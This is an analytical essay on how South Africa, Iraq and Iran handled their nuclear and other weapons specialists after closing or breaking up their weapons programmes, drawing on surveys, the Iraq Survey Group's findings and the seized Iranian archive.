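Buys reports an extremely strong statistical association between how people left and what happened to them next. Part of it is true by definition, since nearly everyone who left by transfer is also recorded as having transferred. The contrast between resignation and redundancy is real, but people usually resign because they already have another job, so it does not show that a laid-off engineer would have found work if he had resigned. People who resigned could control the timing and wait for an offer, whereas laid-off staff had to look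 for work when many colleagues with similar skills were doing the same and the state's arms and nuclear employers were cutting jobs.

Laid-off staff typically spent six months without work, longer than their severance pay lasted. Before April 1992 Armscor paid one week's salary for each completed year of service, or about seven weeks' pay for a person with average service. Denel later paid two weeks per year, or about fourteen weeks' pay. Nearly half of the laid-off staff thought their package unfair. Only 15.6% received any retraining, from organisations that included an estate agency and a computer company. One respondent complained that secrecy had left "gaps" in people's CVs.

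The study classed 71% of laid-off staff as "very dissatisfied", but they did not give this rating themselves. Buys calculated it by multiplying seven scores together and counted any result below 0.5 as very dissatisfied. For example, an engineer might consider his package unfair (0.5), earn less than before (0.5), feel a sense of loss about the programme (0.8) and find some use for his skills in a new job (1.5). If his other answers were neutral, he would score 0.3 and be classed as "very dissatisfied". Some of the gap between the groups comes from the formula, because people who resigned had no redundancy package to rate, so an unfair one could not lower their scores. The study's summary exaggerates the gap further by giving the "very dissatisfied" shares of those who resigned or transferred as 6% and 8%. These are numbers of people, and the actual shares were 19% and 22%.

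Buys asked former staff directly whether they had held a grudge against the organisation when they left, and only 8.5% of respondents, about ten people, said yes. Two thirds felt a sense of loss, half were glad that the programme had ended, and some chose both answers. Only 13.7% thought that South Africa should have kept its weapons. Most of the bitterness was about money and how staff were treated, which an employer can address.

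How staff leave also affects what happens to their skills. Those who resign usually take their skills straight to another workplace. Those who are transferred stay within the state, where officials know who has the skills. Redundancy has the least predictable effect, because it interrupts people's use of their skills and leaves some of them short of money and angry with the only organisation that has a strong interest in their silence.

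### The sixteen who threatened to sell secrets

Some of the anger arose because many of the staff misunderstood the purpose of the funds the government had given Advena to wind up the programme. They believed that part of the money was meant for their severance pay, but management spent it on dismantling the weapons and converting the plant. One group took Denel to court for unfair labour practices. Then, in March 1994, 16 former staff announced that they would reveal information about the programme to the highest bidder unless they received packages worth more than $1 million in total.

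After a group of staff threatened to reveal classified information, Armscor obtained a court injunction barring them from revealing anything sensitive and threatened to prosecute them under the secrecy laws. The staff dropped their threat. Some of them later told Buys, a former manager, in private that they had been bluffing and had never seriously considered giving away classified information. They had every reason to tell him this, but their account is consistent with the fact that no leak from the group is known.

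The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a telegram about the episode, based on South African press reports. It placed the 16 at the nuclear corporation, whereas Buys places them at Advena. Buys is more likely to be right, because he had managed the Advena plant. According to the press reports, the 16 were missile and nuclear scientists who had claimed they would build bombs for anyone who guaranteed their salaries, and who had also threatened to expose the foreign suppliers of the programme's specialised equipment. Exposing the suppliers required no technical knowledge, and a list of them could have embarrassed people in several countries, because South Africa had bought much of the equipment in breach of international sanctions.

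Many of the staff did not know what they were forbidden to say. Two thirds of respondents remembered a briefing on the need for continued secrecy. About 55% understood that everything remained top secret, while 20% thought that only the technical details did. Several could recall no instructions and used their common sense. One respondent told Buys, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested". Three years after the project ended, another had to sign a form denying all knowledge of it.

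In his 2007 report, Buys recommended that any state closing a weapons programme have laid-off staff sign restraint-of-trade agreements, which limit the work people may do after leaving. South Africa had instead relied on its secrecy laws and standard severance terms. His model contract would indefinitely bar signatories from any involvement in nuclear weapons work in any country and from disclosing technical information. They would receive extra money, which he wanted governments to treat as compensation for lost income so that they would not be paying people to obey the law.

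Buys believes that such contracts would have reduced the risk substantially, but nobody has tested this on the staff of a closed weapons programme. Most of what his draft forbids was already a crime in South Africa, so its practical value would come from the payment and from giving everyone the same clear instructions. If the 16 had received both in 1993, they would have had fewer grievances and less leverage.

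### Offers from abroad

Only four respondents (3.4%) said they had received a nuclear or arms-related job offer from another country. One of them had been approached while overseas and had not reported it. Another respondent knew of someone who "had a contact in Syria". About 11% of respondents had worked abroad since leaving. The figure rose to 16% when Buys added people named by their former colleagues. He did not investigate what these jobs were, but thought they were probably harmless.

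These figures are probably too low. Only one person on the old boys' list had an overseas address, so the survey missed most of those who had emigrated for good, the group that would include anyone a foreign recruiter had hired. The clearest case of a specialist taking secrets abroad was unrelated to closure. In the late 1970s, while the explosives programme was still running, an Atomic Energy Board employee defected to the United States, told its intelligence services about the work and received permanent residence.

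Buys rated the overall risk from the former staff as moderate to high, and was surprised that none of them, as far as he knew, had helped another country acquire nuclear weapons. He pointed to strict laws, careful vetting, the staff's sympathy with the West and a policy of telling people only what they needed to know. The small number of offers may have mattered as much as any of these. His survey cannot be used to determine which factors were responsible, and it does not cover Project Coast, the country's chemical and biological weapons programme.

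By 2004 Armscor and the nuclear corporation held only medical and safety records on their former staff, but Buys could still deliver questionnaires to 258 people through the old boys' list. The list would have been more useful than government records to anyone trying to reassemble the team. In his paper for the *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation*, Buys proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency keep a confidential register of people and firms with nuclear weapons skills. He conceded that governments would regard such information as classified, and that recruiters could use a published register to identify whom to approach.

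### The men who supplied Khan

The three men whom police arrested in 2004 over supplies to A. Q. Khan's smuggling network knew one another through the enrichment programme. Gerhard Wisser ran Krisch Engineering, a firm near Johannesburg that represented two German manufacturers and sold their equipment to the state's Uranium Enrichment Corporation. Daniel Geiges was his chief engineer. The third man, Johan Meyer, resigned from the corporation in 1980, started his own business and supplied pipework for the corporation's plants.

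*SA nuclear ring's international links*, a 2004 report in Johannesburg's Mail & Guardian, described Wisser as a supplier to the weapons programme. This is compatible with Buys's account, because the enrichment plants made the material for the weapons. The court papers in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents* include a 1984 firearm licence application that shows how closely Wisser was involved in government contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* records that he and Geiges had immigrated from Germany and Switzerland in the late 1960s. They could not have joined the weapons staff, because the factory gave clearance only to native-born South Africans with no other nationality, but this rule did not apply to suppliers.

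Their contracts with the corporation ended in the mid-1980s, when the enrichment plants were complete. Gotthard Lerch, who had worked for one of the German manufacturers that Wisser represented, then brought them foreign customers. Wisser's group exported equipment to Pakistan in 1994 and 1995, shortly after South Africa tightened its law on such sales. Between 1999 and 2003 Meyer's company, Tradefin, made parts of an enrichment plant for Libya. The scheme came to light after authorities stopped a ship bound for Libya in an Italian port in October 2003.

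Wisser admitted to a commission of €1 million and said that Meyer had received 38 million rand, according to the Mail & Guardian. At their bail hearing, Wisser and Geiges claimed they had thought the plant was for purifying water. Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew it was for nuclear use, though his lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that his client had not known it was going to Libya. Meyer gave evidence for the prosecution in exchange for his freedom. In 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty to seven charges and received a suspended prison sentence. He also forfeited six million rand and €2.8 million in foreign assets, the German broadcaster DW reported. Geiges, who was dying of cancer, also received a suspended sentence.

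All three were contractors, but one of them, Meyer, had previously been an enrichment employee. Buys concludes that none of the weapons staff took part because he counted only people who had worked directly on the explosives or the weapons. If the definition included enrichment staff, Meyer would count as a former specialist of the programme who sold his skills to a foreign weapons effort. There is a good case for this broader definition, because producing the fissile material is usually a bigger job than designing the weapon.

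Lerch did not need to search for unhappy scientists, because he already knew Wisser through ordinary business, and the South African firms were still trading and had their own workshops and staff. Money was the obvious attraction, although redundancy had not left these men in need of it. Meyer had resigned nine years before the weapons programme stopped, and his contracts had ended with the construction work, so better severance terms at Advena would not have applied to him.

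## Keeping teams together in other state bodies: Iraq after 1991

South Africa transferred some of its weapons staff and laid off many of the rest. Iraq tried to keep its nuclear specialists in state jobs between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American-led invasion of 2003, and it forbade many of them to leave. The invasion brought down the government, so outsiders could later question the people involved.

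The main source is *Nuclear*, a volume of the 2004 final report of the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons. The group found that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the nuclear programme's "intellectual capital" and took steps to do so. That capital still decayed, and the group found no concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991.

Much of the evidence about motives comes from detainees who feared prosecution. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, another part of the same report, they tended to blame people who had died or fled. One of the dead was Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, the former head of weapons design, who appears in several of the more suspicious stories.

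### From the weapons programme to the state companies

The programme had several thousand staff when the war ended it. Bombing had wrecked most of the main sites, and the government formally dissolved the organisation in March 1992. Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, oversaw the programme and also ran the Military Industrial Commission (MIC), which owned the state's arms factories. He moved many staff into MIC companies, often as whole groups. Others went to the electricity authority, the industry ministry or the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, where the weapons work had started.

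The Survey Group traced the main groups through a long series of mergers and changes of name.

| Specialists in the weapons programme | First new employer | Employer by the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | Centre for industrial chemical research | Ibn Sina Company |
| Electromagnetic enrichment staff | High Voltage Establishment | Al Tahadi Company |
| Centrifuge enrichment staff | State engineering technology establishment | Al Majd Company |
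| Materials scientists | Several small research centres | Al Raya Company |
| Uranium metallurgists | State metallurgical establishments | Al Zahf al Kabeer Company |

In their new work, Ibn Sina's chemists purified industrial chemicals by methods similar to those used for uranium. The Survey Group thought they would probably have been involved in any new attempt to recover uranium, but it found no sign of one.

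Of the 20 former leaders and specialists whose later positions the group listed, nine had become directors general of state companies or research centres. Faris al-Samarra'i, a centrifuge engineer, ran a company that made copper and brass products. The list consists of examples, so it probably overstates the share of staff who were promoted. A director general's job would also have done little to maintain an engineer's technical skills.

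Officials disagreed about the purpose of the transfers. One scientist thought that Kamil wanted to keep the researchers together for a future weapons programme. Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, who took over the MIC in 1997, said that people had simply gone where their skills were needed. The Survey Group described the transfers in its key findings as an attempt to retain the core of the programme, but wrote in its chapter on the transfers that it had found no clear indication of intent.

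### Exit bans, pay, university contracts and papers at home

The government prevented former weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and the scientists had reason to fear punishment if they disobeyed. Hunter and Salama recount in *Iraq’s WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* that Hussein Shahristani, a scientist at the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to work on a nuclear weapon in the late 1970s and spent eleven years in prison, where he was tortured.

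Exit bans still did not keep everyone. A former Atomic Energy Commission scientist told the Survey Group that many colleagues had left by 1999 because conditions were so poor, and that Saddam then forbade the remaining scientists to leave their posts. The presidential commission that investigated why American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq noted in its *Case Study* that many scientists had gone abroad for better prospects as the economy declined. When a ban follows a wave of departures, the people the state most wanted to keep may already have left.

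Pay was the other main way Iraq kept the teams together. Former nuclear staff at first earned more than their colleagues in the MIC, but Huwaysh abolished the difference. Salaries rose again in the late 1990s, after the UN's Oil-for-Food programme brought in money by letting Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods. Huwaysh remembered Saddam calling the former weapons staff "my people". When Saddam discovered in about 2000 that nuclear staff at the Atomic Energy Commission earned less than those in the MIC, he ordered raises and bonuses for them.

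These raises put the Atomic Energy Commission and the MIC in competition for staff. Many former weapons staff at the MIC now wanted to return to the commission, and its head, Fadil al-Janabi, asked Saddam in about March 2001 to let him gather them there. Saddam told him not to ask for the time being because the MIC needed them for other projects, which suggests that reassembling a nuclear team was not his priority.

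Universities took in people and laboratories from the start. In 1991 managers told staff to clear their workplaces before UN inspectors arrived, and some of the equipment went to colleges in Baghdad, where former weapons staff set up teaching and research laboratories. One university refused a laboratory for fear that the inspectors would find it. Later, scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission could teach one day a week, and most did so or supervised doctoral students, partly for the money.

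The state began to fund university research on a large scale in 1999, after Huwaysh met the heads of the universities to discuss the professors they were losing to better-paid jobs in industry. He allowed each professor to take up to four MIC research contracts. The number of projects rose from about 40 in 1997 to about 3,200 in 2002. The scheme kept academics in their posts and gave students some experience of MIC problems, but the Survey Group found no nuclear weapons research among the projects.

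The government also tried to keep the programme's recorded knowledge. In 1991 Kamil ordered that a senior scientist keep at least one set of the nuclear documents. Mahdi Obeidi, who had headed the centrifuge programme, hid a full set of centrifuge drawings and some components at his home. Kamil reportedly approved this, and Saddam's son Qusay confirmed the order in 1992. Nobody contacted Obeidi about it again. Another enrichment scientist hid papers and equipment near his home without specific orders, choosing items that would be useful if the programme restarted. Amir al-Sadi, formerly Saddam's scientific adviser, insisted that anyone who kept such material had acted alone.

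### Why the skills decayed anyway

Keeping Iraq's specialists together could at most preserve the skills of a team that was still learning. Even in 1991, Iraq had few people who could make the machines in Obeidi's drawings work. The centrifuge staff had one machine running on a test stand, and the electromagnetic plant was producing only micrograms of enriched uranium. The Survey Group judged that a restarted centrifuge programme would have had to redevelop and retest its manufacturing methods, build thousands of machines and gain experience in running them.

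After 1991 the team had little chance to learn more. Former weapons staff rebuilt bombed infrastructure and worked on conventional arms, while sanctions kept the country poor. In the decay model, their new jobs renewed only the skills those jobs used. A chemist at Ibn Sina could keep practising chemistry, but no one in Iraq was practising uranium enrichment. Chemists, metallurgists and centrifuge engineers also now worked for different companies, which may have weakened the links between their specialisms.

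In 1999 Sa'id, the former head of weapons design, persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to build an electromagnetic gun to shoot down aircraft. Saddam was reportedly obsessed with bringing down one of the foreign planes that patrolled Iraq's no-fly zones. The gun converted 1% to 3% of its electrical energy into the projectile's motion, and al-Sadi called the idea ridiculous. He explained that any scientist could present an idea to the presidency, and that people who stood to benefit would then lobby for it.

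Sa'id recruited former colleagues from both the design and enrichment sides of the old programme. One of them, by then at a university, arranged for friends at a state company to supply equipment without telling the company's director. The old personal network therefore still functioned eight years after the closure, although its members were using it to work on a gun that was unlikely to succeed. Al-Sadi also complained that younger scientists could not distinguish proving an idea from being able to mass-produce it. If he was right, the older generation had not passed on one of the more valuable lessons of a large weapons project.

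Iraq's missile engineers kept their skills much better than its nuclear staff, most of whom stayed with the same employer but did different work. The UN allowed Iraq to have missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so the engineers could legally go on designing, building and testing them. *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion findings on delivery systems credit this permission with keeping the engineers employed and the factories largely intact. After inspectors left in 1998, the engineers began to design missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres, but none reached production.

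### Al Hakam and the commercial purpose

The biological programme could keep its staff and equipment together on one site by presenting the site as a civilian plant. Iraq built Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, in the late 1980s to produce biological weapons agents. The plant escaped Allied bombing in 1991, and Iraq told UN inspectors that it made protein for animal feed and pesticides from bacteria. Making these products requires much the same kinds of microbiologists and equipment as a weapons plant, so the claimed civilian purpose gave Iraq a reason to keep both.

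In 1995 Iraq admitted what the Al Hakam plant had originally been for, and the inspectors demolished it the following year. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) summarises the Survey Group's conclusion that Iraq continued some biological weapons research until 1996 and then abandoned it. Before then, Al Hakam was therefore as much a hidden continuation of the weapons programme as a conversion to civilian work. The civilian purpose preserved more than the nuclear transfers did, but only until the inspectors could prove that it was a cover.

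Some of the capability outlasted the plant. In *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report* (Kay 2003), the Survey Group's first head told Congress that two important former weapons biologists had admitted refining relevant processes under the guise of legitimate work, including work on a bacterial pesticide. The final report concluded that Iraq would have had great difficulty restoring effective production, but could have set up an elementary biological programme within a few weeks to a few months. It found no plan to do so. The nuclear staff would have needed years, mainly because they would have had to produce nuclear material first.

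### How retained staff came to look like a live programme

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Their main evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but they turned out to be for rockets. The agencies also cited reports that Iraq was retaining its nuclear staff and had "reassembled" many of them.

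The personnel reports mattered most for the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise. Its analysts correctly judged that the tubes were probably for rockets, but they still agreed that Iraq had restarted the programme, partly because of the reports about its staff. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The Senate intelligence committee later sided with the bureau in *Nuclear Conclusions*, finding that the intelligence did not support the joint estimate.

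The transfers of 1992 made this mistake more likely. Kamil had spread nuclear staff so widely through the arms industry that a suspicious purchase by almost any advanced factory could lead analysts to somebody from the old programme. When Iraq tried to buy a production line for magnets, both sources on the purchase connected it with missiles. Some reports added, correctly, that staff at the proposed site had worked on nuclear weapons, but they were there because Kamil had sent the electromagnetic enrichment group to the site years earlier.

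Since governments also keep good engineers for ordinary reasons, retained staff are weak evidence of a restart. Imagine an analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance of a restart. She expects to see retained staff in 95% of cases where a state is restarting and in 80% of cases where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing them should raise her estimate to about 34%:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

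These percentages are only illustrative, but the estimate will change very little whenever the two likelihoods are close. New work on nuclear material would be much stronger evidence, because a state in Iraq's position had few other reasons to do it in secret.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Bush administration claimed that Saddam was meeting his top nuclear weapons experts. He did hold regular meetings with the Atomic Energy Commission from about 1999, but al-Janabi, who attended some of them, told the Survey Group that they were about air defence, which had become his organisation's first priority.

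Even after the invasion, investigators with access to the scientists could disagree about why Iraq had kept the teams together. In October 2003 Kay testified that some key technical groups from the nuclear programme had "remained largely intact" within the MIC. Some members believed the state was preserving the groups to restart the programme, but none could produce an order or a plan. Arab News (2003) carried a Reuters report in which an expert close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, dismissed Kay's case as opinions "with no apparent supporting evidence".

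Kay had called his testimony a snapshot after three months' work. A year later his successor, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate that Iraq's ability to make nuclear weapons and keep the relevant staff had been in "decay". The two accounts can be reconciled, because a group can stay together and still lose the ability to do its former work. Kay's account is supported by the Survey Group's own chart, which shows the chemists and several other groups staying together through years of reorganisation. President Bush said the day after Duelfer's testimony that it proved Saddam had "retained the knowledge", which described Saddam's aim much more accurately than what he achieved.

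The final report's nuclear volume opens with a quotation that could mislead someone who reads no further. It is an instruction from Saddam to keep nuclear scientists together so that they would be "available when needed", and it ends there with an ellipsis. The body of the volume gives the source as Huwaysh's recollection of an order from 2001 or 2002, under which the scientists were to be available "for starting numerous new projects". Huwaysh did not know what the projects were.

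However, Sa'id applied for a job as director general of a government industrial committee, probably in late 2002. The Survey Group doubted that he would have needed a new post if he had been leading a secret effort to restart the programme.

### After the invasion

The policy of keeping teams together ended when the state that was paying for it collapsed. In May 2003 the occupation authorities barred senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from public employment. They also ordered the removal of all full party members from the top three levels of management in ministries, state companies and universities. This order would have put many directors of the MIC's companies at risk, though it is unclear how many weapons specialists lost their jobs because of it. The MIC did not survive the occupation.

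Coalition forces detained some of the specialists. They held Huda Ammash, whose case Hunter and Salama describe, from May 2003 until December 2005 on suspicion of reviving the biological programme, but never charged her. Rod Barton, a former inspector, said the programme had not been revived. Mohammad al-Izmerly, a chemistry professor, died in custody, and an autopsy requested by his family found a severe head injury, most likely from a blow. Such cases made other scientists less willing to come forward, and some hid or fled.

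People who did come forward also risked being killed. The Washington Times (2004) reported that insurgents had killed nine former weapons officials in the first year of the occupation, and that the Survey Group had questioned all nine. Kay believed that one scientist died because he was talking to the group. But the Survey Group was trying to question every important weapons official it could find, so it would have met most victims from this small profession whatever the killers' motive.

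Gunmen were also murdering academics with no connection to weapons. By September 2005 Iraq's higher education ministry had counted 146 professors killed in two years, including some who taught subjects such as Arabic and history. Discover's *Science in the Crosshairs in Iraq* mentions a pamphlet that listed 461 scientists as targets. Different observers blamed insurgents, militias, kidnappers seeking ransom and foreign powers. The evidence does not show how many of the weapons specialists died because of their former work.

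Officials in Washington worried that the surviving specialists would sell their skills. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in June 2003 that these specialists were the biggest remaining threat from Iraq's weapons programmes. Kay disagreed, arguing that Iraqi technology was no longer advanced and that a foreign buyer would do better with A. Q. Khan's network. His argument is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for chemical ones, which take less equipment. Insurgents were trying to recruit chemical weapons experts by 2004, and a few former Iraqi specialists later worked for Islamic State.

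The United States planned to pay former weapons scientists to do civilian work, but it showed little interest in some of those who volunteered. Obeidi offered to tell the Americans what he knew in return for safety. He asked a reporter for Mother Jones (2005), "Why don’t they want to help me?" He eventually handed over his drawings and settled in the United States.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the nuclear weapons programme, helped to get Iraq's refineries and power stations running again quickly after the 1991 war. He later moved to the United Arab Emirates, and the occupation authorities faced much the same repairs in 2003 without him. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, thought that losing people like Jafar was one reason the work went so much more slowly the second time.

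## Moving specialists into universities and open research: Iran after 2003

Iraq moved many of its former nuclear weapons staff into state companies, where few could practise their old skills. Iran seems to have planned for its specialists to keep using theirs. According to documents that Israeli agents seized in Tehran in 2018, Iranian officials decided in 2003 to break up their nuclear weapons effort and place much of its research in universities and institutes. Physicists and engineers could then continue in the same fields under civilian job titles. Iran denies that it ever had a nuclear weapons effort.

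Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) traces the effort, code-named the Amad Plan, to a decision in the late 1990s to build five nuclear weapons by 2004. Its leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards and a physics professor, so weapons work was linked to universities before the break-up. His staff made quick progress on the weapon itself but lacked the nuclear material.

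In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to ask about others. American troops took Baghdad in April 2003, in a war that Washington had justified by citing Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. By that summer the Iranian government had good reasons to make the Amad Plan harder to find.

### The meetings of August and September 2003

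*Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) describes what happened next, using papers from the seized archive. They wrote it for the Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, and Heinonen had once run the IAEA's inspections. In August and September 2003, a technical committee responsible for Project 110, the warhead part of the Amad Plan, met eight times to carry out new instructions from the defence minister.

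The committee's members divided the work into "overt" and "covert" parts. Overt work was anything they could explain as part of another project. One participant, whom the minutes call Majid, said this would give them an excuse for it. Another, called Masoud, thought one line of neutron research had to stay covert because nobody could pass it off as defensive. The committee also asked whether the work would leave radioactive traces, since inspectors had found them at other Iranian sites that spring. Work that would leave traces was to come later, in a form staff could move at short notice.

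In effect, the committee was also deciding which specialists could work openly, publish and teach, because anyone whose subject had no respectable civilian counterpart would have to remain in the covert part of the programme or change fields.

The minutes also quote one participant as saying that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease". In 2018 Albright and colleagues attributed this to Mohammed-Mehdi Hadavi, a defence ministry official. In 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* attributed the same words to Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist. The later report prints his surname in square brackets after the given names, so the minutes probably identify the speaker only as Mohammed Mahdi, which would fit either man. The Institute also did not know in 2018 whether Majid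 was the physicist Majid Shahriari, but in 2025 it named him as Shahriari without explaining the change.

The assurance about staff numbers would sound like policy if it came from a ministry official, but a scientist might have been defending his colleagues' jobs. The second possibility is consistent with another remark in the minutes, which the Institute attributes to the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi: "We should not lose quality staff and should preserve them in scientific developments".

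A planning document that followed the meetings proposed moving the overt work to two new university centres, one for applied physics and one for research on explosions, and to an existing centre at Malek Ashtar University, which belongs to the defence ministry. The new centres would have no formal link with Project 110, so they would look like ordinary university departments on an organisation chart. However, their supervisor would have to be acceptable to the head of the project.

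On 21 October 2003 Iran promised the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment. Four days later Fakhrizadeh wrote that the general aim was to announce the closure of the Amad Plan and to continue "special activities" as the development of scientific know-how. Between late 2003 and mid-2004 Iran demolished the old Physics Research Centre, where the weapons effort had begun, and later built a sports complex on the site. It told the inspectors that it had cleared the land to return it to the city.

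Member states told the IAEA (2011) that after the order to halt, and before the sites closed, staff stayed in their posts to document what each project had achieved. Iran apparently meant to keep both its records and its specialists, whereas South Africa destroyed its records and dispersed many of its people.

### Where the documents came from

Israel seized the archive, translated it and chose which parts to show. Its officials counted about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, and estimated that this was about a fifth of what the archive held. Albright and colleagues worked from documents obtained from the media and Israeli officials. Prime Minister Netanyahu presented the archive publicly on 30 April 2018, eight days before the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he had long opposed. He had a strong reason to show the most damaging pages, so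 the selection could mislead even if the documents are genuine.

The Institute had a professional translator check Israel's version of the planning document. The minutes are harder to check because in 2018 Israel supplied its own translation without a copy of the Farsi original. The remarks about excuses and staff numbers, which are among the most revealing evidence in the archive, are therefore also among the least certain.

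The IAEA has been able to check parts of the archive. After 2018, according to Iran Watch, its inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all three. They accepted that an old mine might explain the particles at one site, but still judged that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in the early 2000s. These findings make the archive more credible on what Iran did before the break-up, but we can learn very little from them about what former Amad staff did afterwards, because soil samples can't show why a physicist took a university job.

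### From the Amad Plan to SPND

By 2006 many of the overt projects belonged to SADAT, a defence ministry body. The IAEA understood that SADAT had at least seven research centres. A leaked memorandum from Fakhrizadeh, dated December 2005, went to the heads of twelve departments. The centres presented their projects as conventional military research, though some had possible nuclear uses. They relied on universities for laboratories and for students to do the work.

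In mid-2008 Fakhrizadeh, the former director of the weapons effort, became head of Malek Ashtar University and merged the SADAT centres into it. The main successor to the weapons effort was therefore part of a university for more than two years. In February 2011 Fakhrizadeh moved to a site next door and set up the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, usually known by its Farsi initials, SPND. Most of this account comes from intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA, although Iran confirmed much of the information about organisational structures in 2015.

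Iran Watch cites an Israeli estimate that about 70% of the people who had worked on the Amad Plan moved to SPND. Iran Watch does not give the method behind the estimate, which comes from a government hostile to Iran. If the estimate is roughly right, Iran kept far more of its specialists together than South Africa, where about a third of the former staff in Buys's survey had transferred within the state groups.

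SPND also came to do much more than employ former Amad staff. In 2024 a defence ministry spokesman said it had contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 technology firms and served every branch of the armed forces. It had so many partners that most of its contracts probably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so a contract with SPND is weak evidence that a particular professor was doing nuclear weapons research.

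### Professors with defence posts

Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani combined a university career with defence work. He joined the physics department of Imam Hussein University, which is affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, in 1993 and later became head of the department. He was also a senior scientist in the Amad Plan, attended the meetings of 2003 and remained affiliated with the plan's successors. According to Iranian media, he wrote more than 40 scientific articles and supervised many theses. In 2007 he won a national award for exemplary professors, and the UN Security Council put him on its sanctions list as a senior defence ministry scientist. He survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and then ran Iran's civilian nuclear agency for two and a half years.

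Tehranchi rose higher in the universities. The US government says he supervised one of the Amad Plan's projects. He held a research post at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran while the plan was being broken up, became the university's president in 2012, and took charge of the Islamic Azad University system in 2018. Iranian media credit him with at least 98 articles and dozens of supervised theses. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that he kept his ties to SPND throughout.

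The clearest evidence of contact between SPND and the universities is a 2016 memorandum, which the outlet Iran Redline obtained and published. In it, the Institute of Applied Physics and a branch of Islamic Azad University agreed to equip laboratories, carry out joint research and help the institute recruit postgraduates. The institute had the same address and telephone numbers as SPND, and the US Treasury later identified the man who signed for it as the head of an SPND group. The Institute for Science and International Security also finds it significant that Tehranchi became president of the university branch soon afterwards, though that could easily be a coincidence.

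Such careers were common among the senior staff whose names are known. Israel published a list of eleven nuclear scientists it killed in June 2025. The Institute found that all eleven had worked for or with SPND, nine had belonged to the Amad Plan and ten had held university posts. Israel had picked these people out as important to a weapons programme, and the list would not have included junior staff who left early for civilian industry, so these proportions should not be applied to former Amad staff in general.

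In the decay model, specialists in university posts can renew much more of their skill each year than most Iraqi nuclear staff could in the jobs they found after 1991. Two former Amad explosives specialists, for example, published together in 2009 on using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds. A former Soviet specialist had earlier advised Iran on the same process. Staff who knew how to enrich uranium had even better chances to practise, because Iran declared its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2003 and, apart from a partial suspension that ended in early 2006, kept expanding the work openly.

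University research could not renew every skill, because staff could not practise on campus the parts of the work that the committee had considered impossible to explain, and Iran had never built or tested a complete weapon. Nobody outside Iran has been able to measure how much skill the former staff retained. The Iraq Survey Group could question Iraqi scientists after the invasion, but Iran kept the IAEA away from many of the people the agency most wanted to interview.

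### How teaching produces recruits

Universities employ existing specialists and also train new ones. Project 110's committee wanted to preserve staff who were already trained, but those staff would eventually retire. The eleven scientists on Israel's list had an average age of 60 in 2025, so they would have averaged about 38 when the Amad Plan closed.

Suppose a closed programme leaves 100 specialists and 5% of those remaining retire each year. After twenty years, about 36 are left. Now suppose some of them become professors, they and their successors train 30 doctoral students a year, and one in ten of these students later joins defence research. With three recruits a year, retiring at the same rate, there would be about 74 specialists after twenty years, and the number would eventually level off at 60. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small share of students can sustain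 a group that would otherwise shrink to about a third of its size.

A planning paper that The Times of London obtained in 2009 suggests that Iranian officials considered how to staff their research. Albright and colleagues date the paper to 2007 and attribute it to the neutron group of an Institute of Physics. It sets out four years of research, some of it for universities under the group's supervision. The preferred recruits were people who had worked on similar calculations before. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) reports that the group also planned to hire graduate students temporarily for parts of the calculations, and that these students might not have known what the work was for.

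The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that a member state had told inspectors of such a four-year plan, that Iran denied doing any such work, and that one of the earlier indications was weaker than inspectors had thought. Even if the paper is genuine, it is only a plan and a request for staff, and cannot confirm that anyone was hired or that the research took place.

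Amir Hossein Feghhi may be an example of knowledge passing from one generation to the next. He was born in 1978 and received his doctorate in nuclear engineering in 2008. In 2007 and 2008 he published two papers with Shahriari, who was assassinated in 2010. Feghhi later became a professor at Shahid Beheshti University and deputy head of the civilian nuclear agency. However, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group citing unnamed officials, says he worked on the Amad Plan itself. If so, he was a very young member of the original staff rather than part of the next generation.

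Students learn the published physics and the computer methods from such teachers. They are less likely to learn how the parts of a weapons project fit together, because their supervisors cannot discuss this openly. Gorwitz and colleagues describe the students as on "hot standby", but a student who has never heard of the project would still need a lot of training.

### Secrets in dissertations

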